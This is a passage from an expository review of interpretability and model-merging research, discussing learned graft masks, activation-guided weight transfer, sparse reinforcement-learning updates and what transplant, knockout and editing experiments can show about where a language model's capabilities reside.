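*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) instead changes the rules of the backward pass to make the gradient more stable. Like single-gradient scores, this method can cover all neurons at once. However, the paper applies it to values added to activations, so it would need testing on weights.

Zhang and Wang's correction is harder to justify for single transplants. It must be computed separately for each component, and each computation takes about three times as long as a backward pass. An exact transplant needs only a forward pass per prompt and has no approximation error. The warning ratio requires the same calculation as the correction, so it would also be too slow for screening hundreds of thousands of neurons. For any neuron important enough to check, an exact transplant is faster.

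## Selecting many weights at once: learned masks, size of change and activation differences

Scoring components one at a time can miss weights that help only in combination. Researchers can instead search for a whole set of weights and transplant it in one step. In language models, this approach began with Panigrahi and colleagues' model grafting.

### Learning a graft mask

The aim is to find the graft mask γ that gives the transplanted model the lowest error on a task while selecting no more than s weights. With L for the loss on labelled examples, the problem is to

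minimise L(γ ⊙ expert + (1 − γ) ⊙ base), where γ contains at most s ones

Nobody could try every mask. RoBERTa-base has about 85 million weights outside its embedding table, and there are more than 10^37,000 ways to choose 8,500 of them. Gradient descent can't search among zeros and ones either, because it needs to make small changes. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore allow fractions during the search. Each weight gets an adjustable number, S, and the sigmoid function turns it into a value between 0 and 1:

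σ(S) = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

For example, σ(−5) is 0.007 and σ(5) is 0.993. The search starts from a mask γ₀ that contains the 0.001% of weights that fine-tuning changed most, about 850 in all. The value σ(S) then determines how far each entry moves away from this starting mask:

γ = γ₀ ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ₀) ⊙ σ(S)

Raising σ(S) from 0 to 1 removes a weight from the mask if it started there and adds it if it didn't. All the values of σ(S) begin near 0, and the researchers take only 100 gradient steps, which keeps the final mask small. The search changes only S, not the weights of either model.

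This method is closely related to the gradient estimate for single components, because the loss changes at a rate of Δθ × ∂L/∂θ as a mask entry rises, and the first-order score adds up the same product. Later steps recalculate the gradient in the partly transplanted model, so a weight can become useful because of others already in the mask. In the invented SwiGLU neuron, for example, copying the up weight helps only after the gate weight is in place. If the gate weight is in the starting mask because it changed a lot, the search can then add the up weight.

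### Results on RoBERTa

Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether a passage answers a question. They reported results for 12 of the tasks in their main setting, which used 4,096 training examples per class. Each mask selected fewer than 8,500 weights.

| Tasks | Expert's accuracy | Grafted model's accuracy | Expert's calibration error | Grafted model's calibration error | Same answer as the expert |
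|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence | 92.0 | 91.3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 95.2% |
| Two-sentence | 84.3 | 80.9 | 13.2 | 3.6 | 88.9% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points on single-sentence tasks and 3.4 points on sentence-pair tasks. The sentence-pair average includes F1 scores, a related measure, for two tasks. All 12 grafted models kept at least 95% of the expert's accuracy, but with only 64 training examples per class, three of the 13 tasks fell slightly below that level, at 93% to 94%.

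The results look a little weaker as a share of the gap between the base model and the expert. On QNLI, the task of judging whether a passage answers a question, the expert scored 88.0 and the grafted model 84.7, which is 96% of the expert's accuracy. Assuming the base model would score 50, the same as guessing between the two possible answers, the graft closed (84.7 − 50) / (88.0 − 50) = 91% of the gap. If the base model scored 60 instead, the share would be 88%.

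Larger masks add surprisingly little, as the QNLI results show. The third column again assumes a base score of 50.

| Weights copied | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 84.7 | 91% | 1.0 |
| 0.05% | 86.0 | 95% | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 86.0 | 95% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 86.5 | 96% | 3.1 |
| 100% (the expert) | 88.0 | 100% | 10.2 |

Copying a hundred times as many weights closes only another 5% of the gap. The remaining gap may depend on small changes spread over the rest of the network, or 100 steps may be too few to find the best mask of each size.

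Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. If a model is 95% confident in each of 100 answers and 85 of them are right, the error for that group is 10 percentage points. The overall figure averages these errors over groups of answers with similar confidence. The experts were badly overconfident and the grafted models much less so. This is a useful side effect, but it means that a grafted model usually gives the same answer as the expert with different confidence. That difference doesn't affect accuracy, but it would worsen the graft's score on KL divergence from the expert.

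The selected weights were mostly in the middle layers, and mainly in the value matrices, the first layer of each MLP and the normalisation weights, which rescale activations between modules. Sun and colleagues' head and neuron slices leave out both the value and the normalisation weights, so searching those slices could miss some of the changes that grafting selects.

### Finding a solution or creating one

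The main objection to learned masks is that the search may create a solution instead of finding the one the expert uses. The search uses labelled examples to choose between the two models' values for each weight, which is itself a kind of training. Choosing 8,500 weights out of 85 million is equivalent to making about 125,000 independent yes-or-no decisions, and the search had 8,192 labelled examples for QNLI. The starting mask narrows the choice only slightly, since it contains about a tenth of the weights that the final mask may include.

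Panigrahi and colleagues point out that the grafted models mostly agree with the experts, giving the same answer to 88.9% of questions on QNLI. Two accurate models agree on many questions anyway, and these two would agree on about 76% if they made their mistakes independently. Given the accuracies and the agreement rate, the expert was wrong on 12% of questions and both models were wrong on about 8%, so the grafted model repeated about two thirds of the expert's mistakes. This suggests that the two models have a good deal in common, but hard questions also cause shared mistakes. A better comparison would be the agreement between two experts trained separately on the same task.

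They also stress that grafting does not retrain the weights. That alone does not answer the objection, because choosing the weights could have the same effect as training them. But another of their experiments helps to answer it. They started from the base model and trained only the weights at the selected positions. On QNLI the retrained model scored 87.4 against the graft's 84.7. On SNLI, a related task with pairs of statements that neither model had been trained on, it scored 66.4 against the graft's 80.1. So the expert's values at these positions contained something that retraining the same positions did not reproduce. The retrained models' SNLI scores varied widely between runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

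Masks learned from very little data provide further evidence. *Localize-and-Stitch* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used a similar search with only eight examples per class. Models that combined several experts were more accurate when this search selected the experts' weights than when the weights were selected by how much they had changed. For a two-class task, that is sixteen examples, which leave much less room for creating a general solution than 8,192 do.

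A more direct test would be to shuffle the entries of Δθ within each weight matrix and then learn a mask as usual. The shuffled differences would have the same sizes but would no longer correspond to anything the expert learned. If a mask over them also reached about 85% on QNLI, the search would be creating the solution. If the score stayed near the base model's, the expert's own changes would have to be responsible for the 85%. The existing evidence makes it unlikely that the search creates the whole solution, but it probably adds something to the score, since it adjusts the mask to the task.

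### The effect of the optimiser

The results above come from experts trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Panigrahi and colleagues also trained experts with AdamW, which is more commonly used for language models. In those trained on one task, they found no sparse grafts that performed well, so one can't assume that an ordinary expert has a small set of weights that restores its ability.

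A plausible explanation is that AdamW spreads the changes more evenly across the weights. If one weight's gradient is 100 times as large as another's, SGD moves it 100 times as far. AdamW divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so the two weights move about the same distance. The ability may then depend on many small changes, with no small subset enough to restore it.

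Sparse grafts returned when the researchers added an L1 penalty during fine-tuning, with a strength of 0.001:

training objective = task loss + 0.001 × sum of |Δθ| over all weights

The penalty grows by the same amount for each unit of change, so a weight that barely helps the task is better left at its original value. Training with the penalty shows that developers can produce an expert whose ability is easy to localise. But the penalty changes the expert, so an expert trained without it may store the ability elsewhere.

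The one exception was a model trained with AdamW on eight tasks together, which had small task-specific grafts without any penalty. Panigrahi and colleagues speculate that learning many tasks at once encourages a model to keep them apart. If so, skills might be easier to localise in instruction-tuned models, which also learn many tasks, than the single-task results suggest, but one RoBERTa model is little evidence for this.

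### Why the size of the change is a poor guide

A much simpler method is to copy the weights that training changed most, which needs no task data or search. It works poorly for small sets of weights because a large change can have a small effect. Suppose training moved one weight by 0.10 and another by 0.01, and the readout rises by 0.1 per unit of the first weight and by 5 per unit of the second. The estimated gains are 0.01 and 0.05. Ranking by size puts the first weight far ahead, although the second contributes five times as much. Ranking by size also ignores whether a change helps or harms the capability.

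Panigrahi and colleagues found that small sets of weights chosen by learned masks did much better than small sets of the most-changed weights. In experiments by He and colleagues, selecting by size of change took 5% to 10% of the weights to match a learned mask that used about 1%. A large enough set of the most-changed weights will include many of the important ones along with unimportant ones, which is acceptable for compressing a model but unhelpful for finding out which changes matter.

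### Selecting by activation differences: ACT

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, choose weights by comparing what the two models compute. Their method is called ACT, short for Activation-Guided Channel-wise Ability Transfer. It works with channels: a channel is one number in the output of a weight matrix, and the row of weights that produces it is what ACT copies. The procedure has four steps:

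1. Run both models on the same examples of an ability, such as science questions in Arabic with their answers.
2. For each channel, average the absolute difference between the two models' outputs over all the answer tokens.
3. Rank the channels of all layers together and select the top few per cent. If there are several abilities, combine their selections.
4. Move the selected rows towards the expert's values and leave the others unchanged. A short round of fine-tuning can follow.

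In the fourth step, Jin and colleagues usually add only a fraction of Δθ (0.4 or 0.7 in their main experiment), so the transplant is partial.

The main experiment uses two models derived from Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct receives weights from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the general model. The receiving model is already specialised, and the general model counts as the expert because it does better on science questions. The researchers analysed mathematics and science in 11 languages, with 1,500 translated examples for each subject in each language. They then tried to restore science ability in nine of the languages (Arabic, Bengali, Hungarian, Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Vietnamese) while keeping the maths model's ability to do mathematics in English and Chinese.

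| Model | Mathematics, 2 languages | Science, 9 languages | Share of the science gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths model | 88.2 | 12.3 | 0% |
| General model | 78.0 | 25.5 | 100% |
| Maths model after transplant | 87.4 | 16.0 | 28% |
| Maths model after fine-tuning | 81.2 | 16.7 | 33% |
| Maths model after transplant and fine-tuning | 85.0 | 19.2 | 52% |

The transplant alone closed 28% of the gap and lowered the mathematics score by less than one point. Three other ways of transferring the general model's weights closed between 5% and 8%, including one that keeps the most-changed weights and one that keeps a random selection and scales it up. This is evidence that activation differences can be a better guide for selecting weights than the size of the change.

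#### What the fine-tuning obscures

The best result, 19.2, is hard to interpret as a transplant score because fine-tuning updated all the weights, including the transplanted ones, on examples of the ability the researchers wanted to restore. Fine-tuning alone, without a transplant, raised the science score to 16.7, so most of the improvement from 12.3 to 19.2 could have come from training.

The difference between 16.0 and 19.2 also can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone, because the first transplant covered 4.73% of the weights and added 0.4 times the parameter difference, while the second covered 11.35% and added 0.7 times the difference. Separating the two effects would require the second transplant's score before fine-tuning.

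The fairest comparison is between fine-tuning with a transplant, which scored 19.2, and fine-tuning without one, which scored 16.7. The 2.5-point difference suggests that the transplant gave training a better starting point, but the benefit was uneven. Telugu improved by 10 points, over 40% of the total gain, while Japanese, Thai and Vietnamese did worse with the transplant.

The science scores are also hard to interpret. They come from GPQA, whose multiple-choice questions have four options, so random guessing should score about 25%. The general model averages 25.5%, barely above chance, and the maths model scores only 12.3%. A model usually scores that far below chance because many of its answers contain no valid choice. The transplant may therefore have restored the tendency to give a readable answer in the right language more than any knowledge of science.

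#### What an activation difference measures

A large activation difference does not mean that training changed the channel's own weights much. Write w for a row of weights and x for its input, with b and e for the receiving model and the expert. The difference between their outputs is

w_e·x_e − w_b·x_b = (w_e − w_b)·x_e + w_b·(x_e − x_b)

The first term comes from changes to the row itself and the second from changes in earlier layers. If the row is identical in the two models, the first term is zero, but the second can still put the channel at the top of the ranking, even though copying the row would do nothing. The late neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example has the same problem.

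The mixture of the two terms may explain why activation differences and weight changes select such different channels. In the main comparison of the two 7B models, only 3.8% to 5.6% of the top 1% of channels by activation difference were also in the top 1% by weight change, although the overlap reached about 20% for some other languages. Jin and colleagues take this to mean that activations reveal parameters that matter for an ability but changed little in training. That may be right for some channels, but others may have inherited their activation difference from earlier layers.

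The selected channels also seem to depend more on the language than on the subject. Arabic science shared 80.9% of its channels with Arabic mathematics but only 26.5% with English science. This fits the suspicion that the transplant mainly affected how the model handled the language, and it's a reason to be careful with the researchers' description of these channels as ability-specific.

In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues combined three experts based on Llama-2-13B. The best setting selected 90% of the channels for each ability and was hardly better than adding up the experts' changes without selection. ACT may work on models of this size, but this experiment provides little evidence about whether a small set of channels is enough.

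### Masks for larger models

Learned masks have also moved beyond RoBERTa-base. He and colleagues simplified the search by letting σ(S) serve directly as the mask and adding a penalty on its size:

minimise L(base + σ(S) ⊙ Δθ) + λ × sum of σ(S)

In this formula, λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. With about 1% of the weights, He and colleagues' grafts kept 99% of the experts' accuracy on average, both on 12 language tasks in RoBERTa-base and on eight image tasks in CLIP. Their masks and those of the original method did almost equally well in RoBERTa, but in CLIP their masks reached 89.5% and the original ones 87.1%, compared with 90.5% for the experts. They suggest that the original search stops too early.

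Their largest model was GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. The experts were models that other developers had already published. The researchers learned the masks on different data sets from those they used for testing, which makes it less likely that the search merely fitted the test. The grafts kept 95% of the experts' accuracy on average, but this figure includes accuracy that guessing alone would give. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, the expert scored 27.3% and the graft 26.4%, so the graft kept 97% of the expert's accuracy. But the expert scored only 2.3 points above the 25% expected from guessing, which left little ability to restore, and the graft recovered 61% of that gap.

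This approach is hard to apply to large models because the search trains an extra number for every weight. A model with seven billion weights needs seven billion more numbers, so the search takes roughly as much memory as fine-tuning. Learning a single mask entry for each neuron and head instead would require only about 230,000 numbers in Llama-3.2-3B, and would make the result easier to compare with transplants of single components.

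Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, avoid the search altogether. Their TALL-masks start from the sum of several experts' parameter differences. To reconstruct one expert, they keep an entry of the sum if it is closer to that expert's own change than zero is:

keep the entry if |expert's change| ≥ λ × |sum − expert's change|

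Suppose λ = 1, the expert changed a weight by 0.03, and all the experts' changes to that weight sum to 0.05. Keeping the sum gives an error of 0.02 and dropping it gives an error of 0.03, so the mask keeps it. If the sum were 0.10, keeping it would give an error of 0.07, so the mask would drop it. The researchers choose λ for each task by testing a few values on held-out examples.

For 20 image tasks, this reduced the storage for the experts from 57 to 8.2 gigabytes and kept 99.7% of their accuracy. A mask needs only one bit per weight, while a full copy of a model usually needs 32. *Localizing Task Information* is mainly about compression, and its masks are poorly suited to finding a small set of weights responsible for a capability. According to calculations by He and colleagues, the usual settings select at least a quarter of the weights on average. When they limited the masks to 1% of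 the weights, models merged with them performed poorly. The entries the masks keep also include other experts' changes, so adding them to the base model is not strictly a transplant from one expert.

*Training-free Task Classification for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2026) still compares its method with TALL-masks and with EMR-Merging, which also applies a separate mask for each task to one shared set of changes. Mask methods now cover larger models and more tasks, but mostly by using larger masks or simpler selection rules. The original result of 0.01% does not seem to hold for every model and training method.

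### Sparse changes from reinforcement learning

Some experts differ from the model they started from in relatively few weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers or by teaching it to prefer better answers to worse ones. Across ten models and seven algorithms, between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed effectively the same. Supervised fine-tuning on given answers left only 6% to 15% effectively unchanged.

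The cause seems to be the training data more than the algorithm. Fine-tuning a model on correct answers that it had generated itself also left about 90% of the weights unchanged. DPO, one of the preference-based algorithms, changed over 90% of the weights when the training answers were unlike what the model would write. A model that already gives the training answers a high probability needs less adjustment.

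Numerical precision probably contributes too. The models store weights in bfloat16, where neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are almost 0.008 apart, so a smaller change to a weight in that range can be lost in rounding. This could be one reason the normalisation weights, which typically start at 1, received almost no updates, although they were prominent in the masks of Panigrahi and colleagues and of He and colleagues. Mukherjee and colleagues also count differences of up to 0.00001 as no change.

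For a transplant, it doesn't matter why two weights are equal. The changed weights form a ready-made mask, and its restoration effect should be almost exactly 1 because copying every change reproduces the expert. The mask excludes weights that can't matter, but it doesn't show which of the remaining 4% to 31.5% do.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested their subnetworks by training instead of transplanting. They returned to the starting model, trained only the weights that had changed in the first run, and scored slightly higher than with full training, for example 72.2 instead of 69.8 on a mathematics test. They also report that the two trained models were identical when they ignored differences below 0.0001. But reinforcement learning may change many weights by less than that, in which case even the starting model would look similar to the expert by this measure.

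The changed weights overlap between training runs more than chance would predict. When two runs used different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the data and algorithm also differed, 59% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, and 33% the other way round, compared with 23% and 13% expected by chance. Some weights therefore seem more likely to change whatever the model is learning, which is another reason not to treat a changed weight as evidence of a particular capability.

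Nearly every weight matrix in every layer had a similar proportion of changed weights. If a fifth of the weights in Llama-3.2-3B changed and were spread this evenly, a typical neuron would contain about 1,800 changed weights out of 9,216. Reinforcement learning would narrow the search for individual weights considerably, but researchers looking for neurons or heads would still have to test almost all of them.

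## From a high score to the claim that a slice carries the capability

Suppose that transplanting a small slice closes 80% of the gap in answers written in capitals. It is tempting to conclude that the slice carries the ability to follow this instruction. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The transplant closes much of the gap.
2. The gap reflects this capability and not a general improvement.
3. The effect comes from what the slice contains.
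4. No other slice would do as well.
5. Therefore, the slice carries the capability.

The restoration effect measures only how much of the gap the transplant closes. The other premises need their own experiments, and any of them can be false even when the score is 0.8.

### Sufficiency, necessity and specificity

These experiments test three properties of a slice:

- **Sufficiency:** transplanting the slice into the base model restores the capability.
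- **Necessity:** the expert loses the capability when the slice goes back to the base model's values.
- **Specificity:** changing the slice affects this capability and leaves others alone.

A slice can have any of these without the others.

Researchers often test necessity with a knockout, which switches a component off, for instance by setting its output to zero, to see whether the component matters at all. A reverse transplant instead gives the component back its base model weights, which tests whether the change made in later training matters. If a neuron became essential for grammar in pretraining and hardly changed afterwards, knocking it out would ruin the expert's answers, but restoring its base weights would make almost no difference.

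### Two slices that depend on each other

Single transplants can be badly misleading when slices work together. Suppose training changed only two slices, A and B, so copying both fully restores the capability. The table compares three ways the two slices could produce the capability. Each loss is the share of the gap between the base model and the expert that reopens when a slice of the expert is reset to the base model's values.

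| | Capability needs both | Either is enough | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant A alone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Transplant B alone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Transplant both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from reversing A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Loss from reversing B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Loss from reversing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 | 0 |

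If a capability needs two slices together, transplanting either one alone restores none of it. If either slice is enough, each looks like the whole explanation, although the expert could do without it. Reverse transplants, which copy a slice of the base model into the expert, remove the capability in the first case and leave it intact in the second, so running both tests shows which case applies.

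The Shapley value comes from game theory and divides a joint result among its contributors. It is the average gain from adding a slice, taken over every order in which one could add the slices. With two slices there are two orders, so

Shapley value of A = ½ × (score of A alone) + ½ × (score of both − score of B alone)

The second bracket is the loss from reversing A, since the expert without A's changes has only B's. The Shapley value here is therefore the average of the forward and reverse scores. Shapley values always add up to the score of the full set, which makes them useful for dividing credit. But they are the same in all three columns, so they don't show how the slices work together. The interaction, which is the score of both slices minus the two single scores, does show this.

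In the CLIP experiment by Liao and colleagues, two sets of weights closed 0.81 and 0.99 of the gap separately, which is close to the case in which either slice is enough. If the two sets together close the whole gap, their Shapley values are 0.41 and 0.59 and their interaction is −0.80. The gate and up columns of the invented SwiGLU neuron are closer to the case in which both slices are needed. The up column alone lowered the activation by 0.60, but its Shapley value is +1.90 because it raises the activation substantially once the gate column is in place.

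Exact Shapley values need a score for every subset of slices, and each added slice doubles the number of subsets. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used knockouts to test all 31 non-empty subsets for groups of five attention heads. For some tasks one head accounted for most of the effect, while for others the effect came from all five together. Twenty heads would need about a million tests. Averaging over random orders of the slices avoids testing every subset, but a single order of all the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B would take about 25 hours at the speed Sun and colleagues report. This method is more practical for large slices, since a thousand random orders of the model's 56 attention and MLP modules would take roughly six hours.

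### Copying and removing sets of components

Sun and colleagues define the ideal result of a search as the smallest set of components whose transplant brings the base model's internal state close enough to the anchor direction:

minimise the number of components in S, subject to similarity(base model with S transplanted, anchor) ≥ τ

Here τ is the required similarity. They test the top-ranked components as a set instead of solving this problem directly. Such a set can miss components that help only in combination and can contain several that do the same job.

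They restored the sets in the base model, knocked them out in the expert, and compared them with random sets. They say they use the same replacement rule for restoration and removal, which suggests that their knockouts are reverse transplants. The next table gives the main results for the capitals task in Llama-3.2-3B, where "early" and "late" mean before and after the anchor layer.

| Components | Knockout in the expert | Restoration in the base model |
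|---|---|---|
| Early heads, ranked by activation patching | A few heads cause a sharp loss | Limited recovery |
| Early neurons, ranked by weight scores | Strong loss | Much stronger recovery |
| Late heads | Some matter | Weak recovery |
| Late neurons | Rapid loss | Large recovery |

The early heads are necessary but far from sufficient, which makes sense if they pass on a signal that the base model doesn't produce. But part of the contrast may be because the head slices are smaller and incomplete.

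The pattern held for the title task in all three Llama models. Sun and colleagues also found the contrast between heads and neurons on the capitals task in small models from three other families, Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They did not separate early components from late ones in those models. So it does not seem peculiar to one model, although all these tests concern simple formatting rules.

#### Why the early neurons fail abruptly

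As early neurons were removed, the expert's ability to write in capitals changed little at first and then collapsed. Removing late neurons reduced it more gradually. A simple threshold would produce the abrupt pattern. Suppose ten early neurons each add 1 to a signal, and later layers produce capitals only if the signal is at least 7. The expert can lose any three of these neurons without a visible effect, but losing a fourth ends the behaviour. In the base model, transplanting six of them has no visible effect, and transplanting a seventh restores the behaviour completely.

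In this example, transplanting or reverse transplanting any one neuron would score zero on accuracy, even though the ten neurons together account for the whole capability and each has a Shapley value of 0.1. Measuring the signal instead of accuracy would give the same 0.1 for each neuron transplanted alone, which is a good reason to use an internal readout for the search and accuracy for the final set.

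A collapse could also mean that the knockout damaged the model generally. The comparison with random sets makes this less likely, and so do the sample answers Sun and colleagues present, in which the expert doesn't follow the formatting rule after the knockout. But a few samples are weak evidence, and scores on unrelated tasks at each step of the knockout would be better evidence.

#### Restoring the top 5%

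Sun and colleagues also transplanted the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base models. They report that this restored a substantial part of the ability to follow the six instructions in all three Llama models, and that components chosen by weight scores consistently did better than those chosen by activation patching.

A high score is good evidence that the selected set is sufficient for much of the capability, but weaker evidence that the capability is concentrated in a few places. In Llama-3.2-3B, 5% of the heads and neurons contain about 132 million weights, and many of these may contribute nothing. One could test this by resetting small groups of neurons to the base model's values and keeping each reset that preserves the restored capability. If a tenth of the set were enough, we could say much more precisely where the capability lies.

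### The capability or a general improvement

A slice could help with capitals simply because it makes the base model more responsive to any request. The cross-task test by Sun and colleagues is some evidence against this, because the restored neurons usually helped most with the instruction used to select them, especially when weight scores picked the neurons directly.

They also compared the top-ranked components for the six instructions and found little overlap in any of the three Llama models. They conclude that the tasks share a general organisation but use partly different components. This is plausible, but noise in the rankings could also make the lists differ. Ranking the components for the same instruction on two separate sets of prompts would show how much the lists differ from noise alone. If those two lists shared 90% of their neurons, while lists for different instructions shared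 10%, the difference would clearly come from the tasks.

When looking for important heads, Quirke measures specificity as the damage a knockout does to the target task minus the largest damage it does to any other task. The same subtraction works for transplants. If a slice closes 0.6 of the gap on capitals and the most it closes on any other task is 0.2, its specificity is 0.4. A slice that closes 0.6 of the gap on every task has a specificity of 0. The result depends heavily on which other tasks are tested.

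Another check is to remove or reverse the instruction. A slice that makes the base model write everything in capitals, whatever the prompt says, would pass every test on prompts that ask for capitals. It would have restored the behaviour but not the ability to follow the instruction. Researchers can catch this by testing the transplanted model on three versions of each prompt: one that asks for capitals, one that asks for lower case and one that mentions neither. Only the first should produce text all in capitals.

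### Latent ability in the base model

Even if a transplant's effect is specific, the slice may not store the capability. Controls with random slices of the same size rule out the possibility that any set of changes would have the same effect. If the mask was learned, the search may have created the solution. A more basic problem is that the slice may only switch on something the base model could already do.

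Suppose a base model has all the machinery for writing in capitals, because its pretraining text contained many headlines and legal notices, but doesn't use it when a user asks for capitals. Instruction tuning then changes one neuron so that it detects the request and activates the machinery. Transplanting this neuron into the base model restores the capability in full, while transplanting the machinery has no effect because its weights are the same in both models. Yet knocking out either one in the tuned model would end the behaviour.

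The restoration effect in this case identifies what training changed, but the mechanism that writes the capitals is mostly elsewhere. This is true of every transplant to some degree, because Δθ leaves out whatever the two models have in common. If "carries the capability" means that the slice contains the whole mechanism, no transplant into a capable base model can establish that claim.

Steering brought the base models close to the experts' accuracy without changing any weights, which suggests that much of the ability needed for the six formatting tasks was already latent in them. The base models must already have been able to turn the signal into correctly formatted text, but they lacked a reliable way to produce the signal from the instruction. A score near zero is therefore poor evidence that a base model lacks an ability.

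The answer could be different for other capabilities, and researchers can test this in two ways. They can give the base model a few examples in the prompt before any transplant. If it then performs nearly as well as the expert, a successful slice probably helps the model use an ability it already has. They can also transplant the same slice into earlier pretraining checkpoints. If the slice works only in later checkpoints, it depends on something the model learned in between. If the slice works equally well in very early checkpoints, it probably contains more of the mechanism. However, an early checkpoint may represent everything differently, and the slice could fail for that reason alone.

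### A stress test for attention heads

Claims about what a component contains often rest on several kinds of evidence that seem to support each other. Quirke examined how far such evidence goes for attention heads in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. There were four tests:

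1. Knock out the head and see whether the model gets worse at the task.
2. Check whether a simple classifier can read the task from the head's activation.
3. Knock out the head, put its own activation back in the same prompt, and see whether the damage disappears.
4. Copy the head's activation into a different prompt and see whether the requested computation comes with it.

The Qwen model's handling of clock times shows how strong results can mislead. Knocking out five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest effect on any other kind of prompt was 0.486, a factor of about 1.6. The leading head's activation contained readable information about the task, and restoring it at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. These results make it seem that this head gives the later layers the information about which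 operation to perform.

Quirke then copied the head's activation from a prompt that asked for addition into one that asked for subtraction. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but this did not show that the choice of addition had transferred, because the rise was 1.338 in a control where the two prompts asked for the same operation. The activation had moved general information about the prompt. The failure was clearer in other heads. One head in the Llama model repaired all the damage in its own prompt but changed the answer's log-probability by only 0.001 in another prompt.

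No head or head set that went through all four tests passed the last one. However, the full version of that test covered only attention heads, in about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The method might also have missed a success. In one check, adding a known task direction raised the Qwen model's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In another, a small model trained for the purpose did switch operations, but only one of three training runs produced a state suitable for the test. Quirke therefore claims only that the first three kinds of evidence do not show that a transferable state exists in these models, not that there is none.

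These experiments copied activations rather than parameters, so they don't contradict any transplant score, but they are a reason to be careful when describing what a head does. Sun and colleagues found that the important heads attend much more to the words of the instruction in the experts than in the base models. Together with the knockouts, this supports the view that the heads help to read the instruction, but it doesn't show that a particular head contains "write in capitals" in a form that the model could use elsewhere.

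A comparable stress test for weights would use two experts trained from the same base model, one to write in capitals and one to avoid commas. Researchers would copy the capitals slice into the no-commas expert and check whether that expert now wrote in capitals and still avoided commas. As a control, they would copy into it a slice from the same position in a third expert, trained on something unrelated.

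### Whether another slice would do as well

The last premise could mean that no other part of this expert can restore the capability. A reverse transplant tests this by removing the slice's changes from the expert. If the expert still writes in capitals, its other changes are enough to produce the capability. The premise could also mean that training had to put the capability in this slice, and the evidence for that is fairly discouraging.

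#### Locating a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring MLP layers. The tracing effect is the share of the right answer's lost probability that this restores.

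They then used ROME, an editing method that changes one weight matrix in one layer, to make the model complete the sentence with a false answer. Their measure of success is

rewrite score = (probability of the new answer after the edit − before) / (1 − before)

For example, if an edit raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.97, the score is 0.97. If editing a fact works better where the model stores it, facts with a large tracing effect at some layer should be easier to rewrite at that layer.

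The tracing effect did little to predict the rewrite score. At layer 6, the usual place for these edits, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

One reason for the weak correlation is that nearly every edit worked. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation to predict. But this can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

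Their suggested explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit in one layer can override information that the model normally adds in another. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong, because it shows where the model's activations carry a fact, whereas an editor needs to know where a change to the weights would alter the answer. The experiments cover short factual sentences and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to instruction following in the same way.

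#### Edits at random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model with 1,024 attention heads, using 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. An earlier method had selected the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each. Wang and Veitch did the same to 16 random sets of 16 heads, and the selected heads were clearly better. Many researchers would have taken this as enough evidence that truthfulness was localised.

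But the fixed vectors were far from the best possible edits, and they might have suited the selected heads better because the vectors and the selected heads came from the same activation statistics. So Wang and Veitch trained the edits, using a standard method for making a model prefer one answer to another and restricting the change to the chosen heads. Training edits to the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training edits to all the heads, but training edits to the random sets often worked just as well.

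They then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these edits matched the result of the full training, though none of the five heads had stood out in the original selection. If the sample is representative, editing any one of about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would be enough. A successful edit at one head is therefore very weak evidence of where the model normally represents truthfulness.

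A transplant is a stricter test than a trained edit, because researchers copy the expert's values unchanged instead of adjusting them to make the slice succeed. If a selected slice restores the capability and random slices do not, the selected slice really does differ from the random ones in this expert. But the finding about trained edits suggests that the difference could be partly an accident of training, and that another run might have used other heads or neurons.

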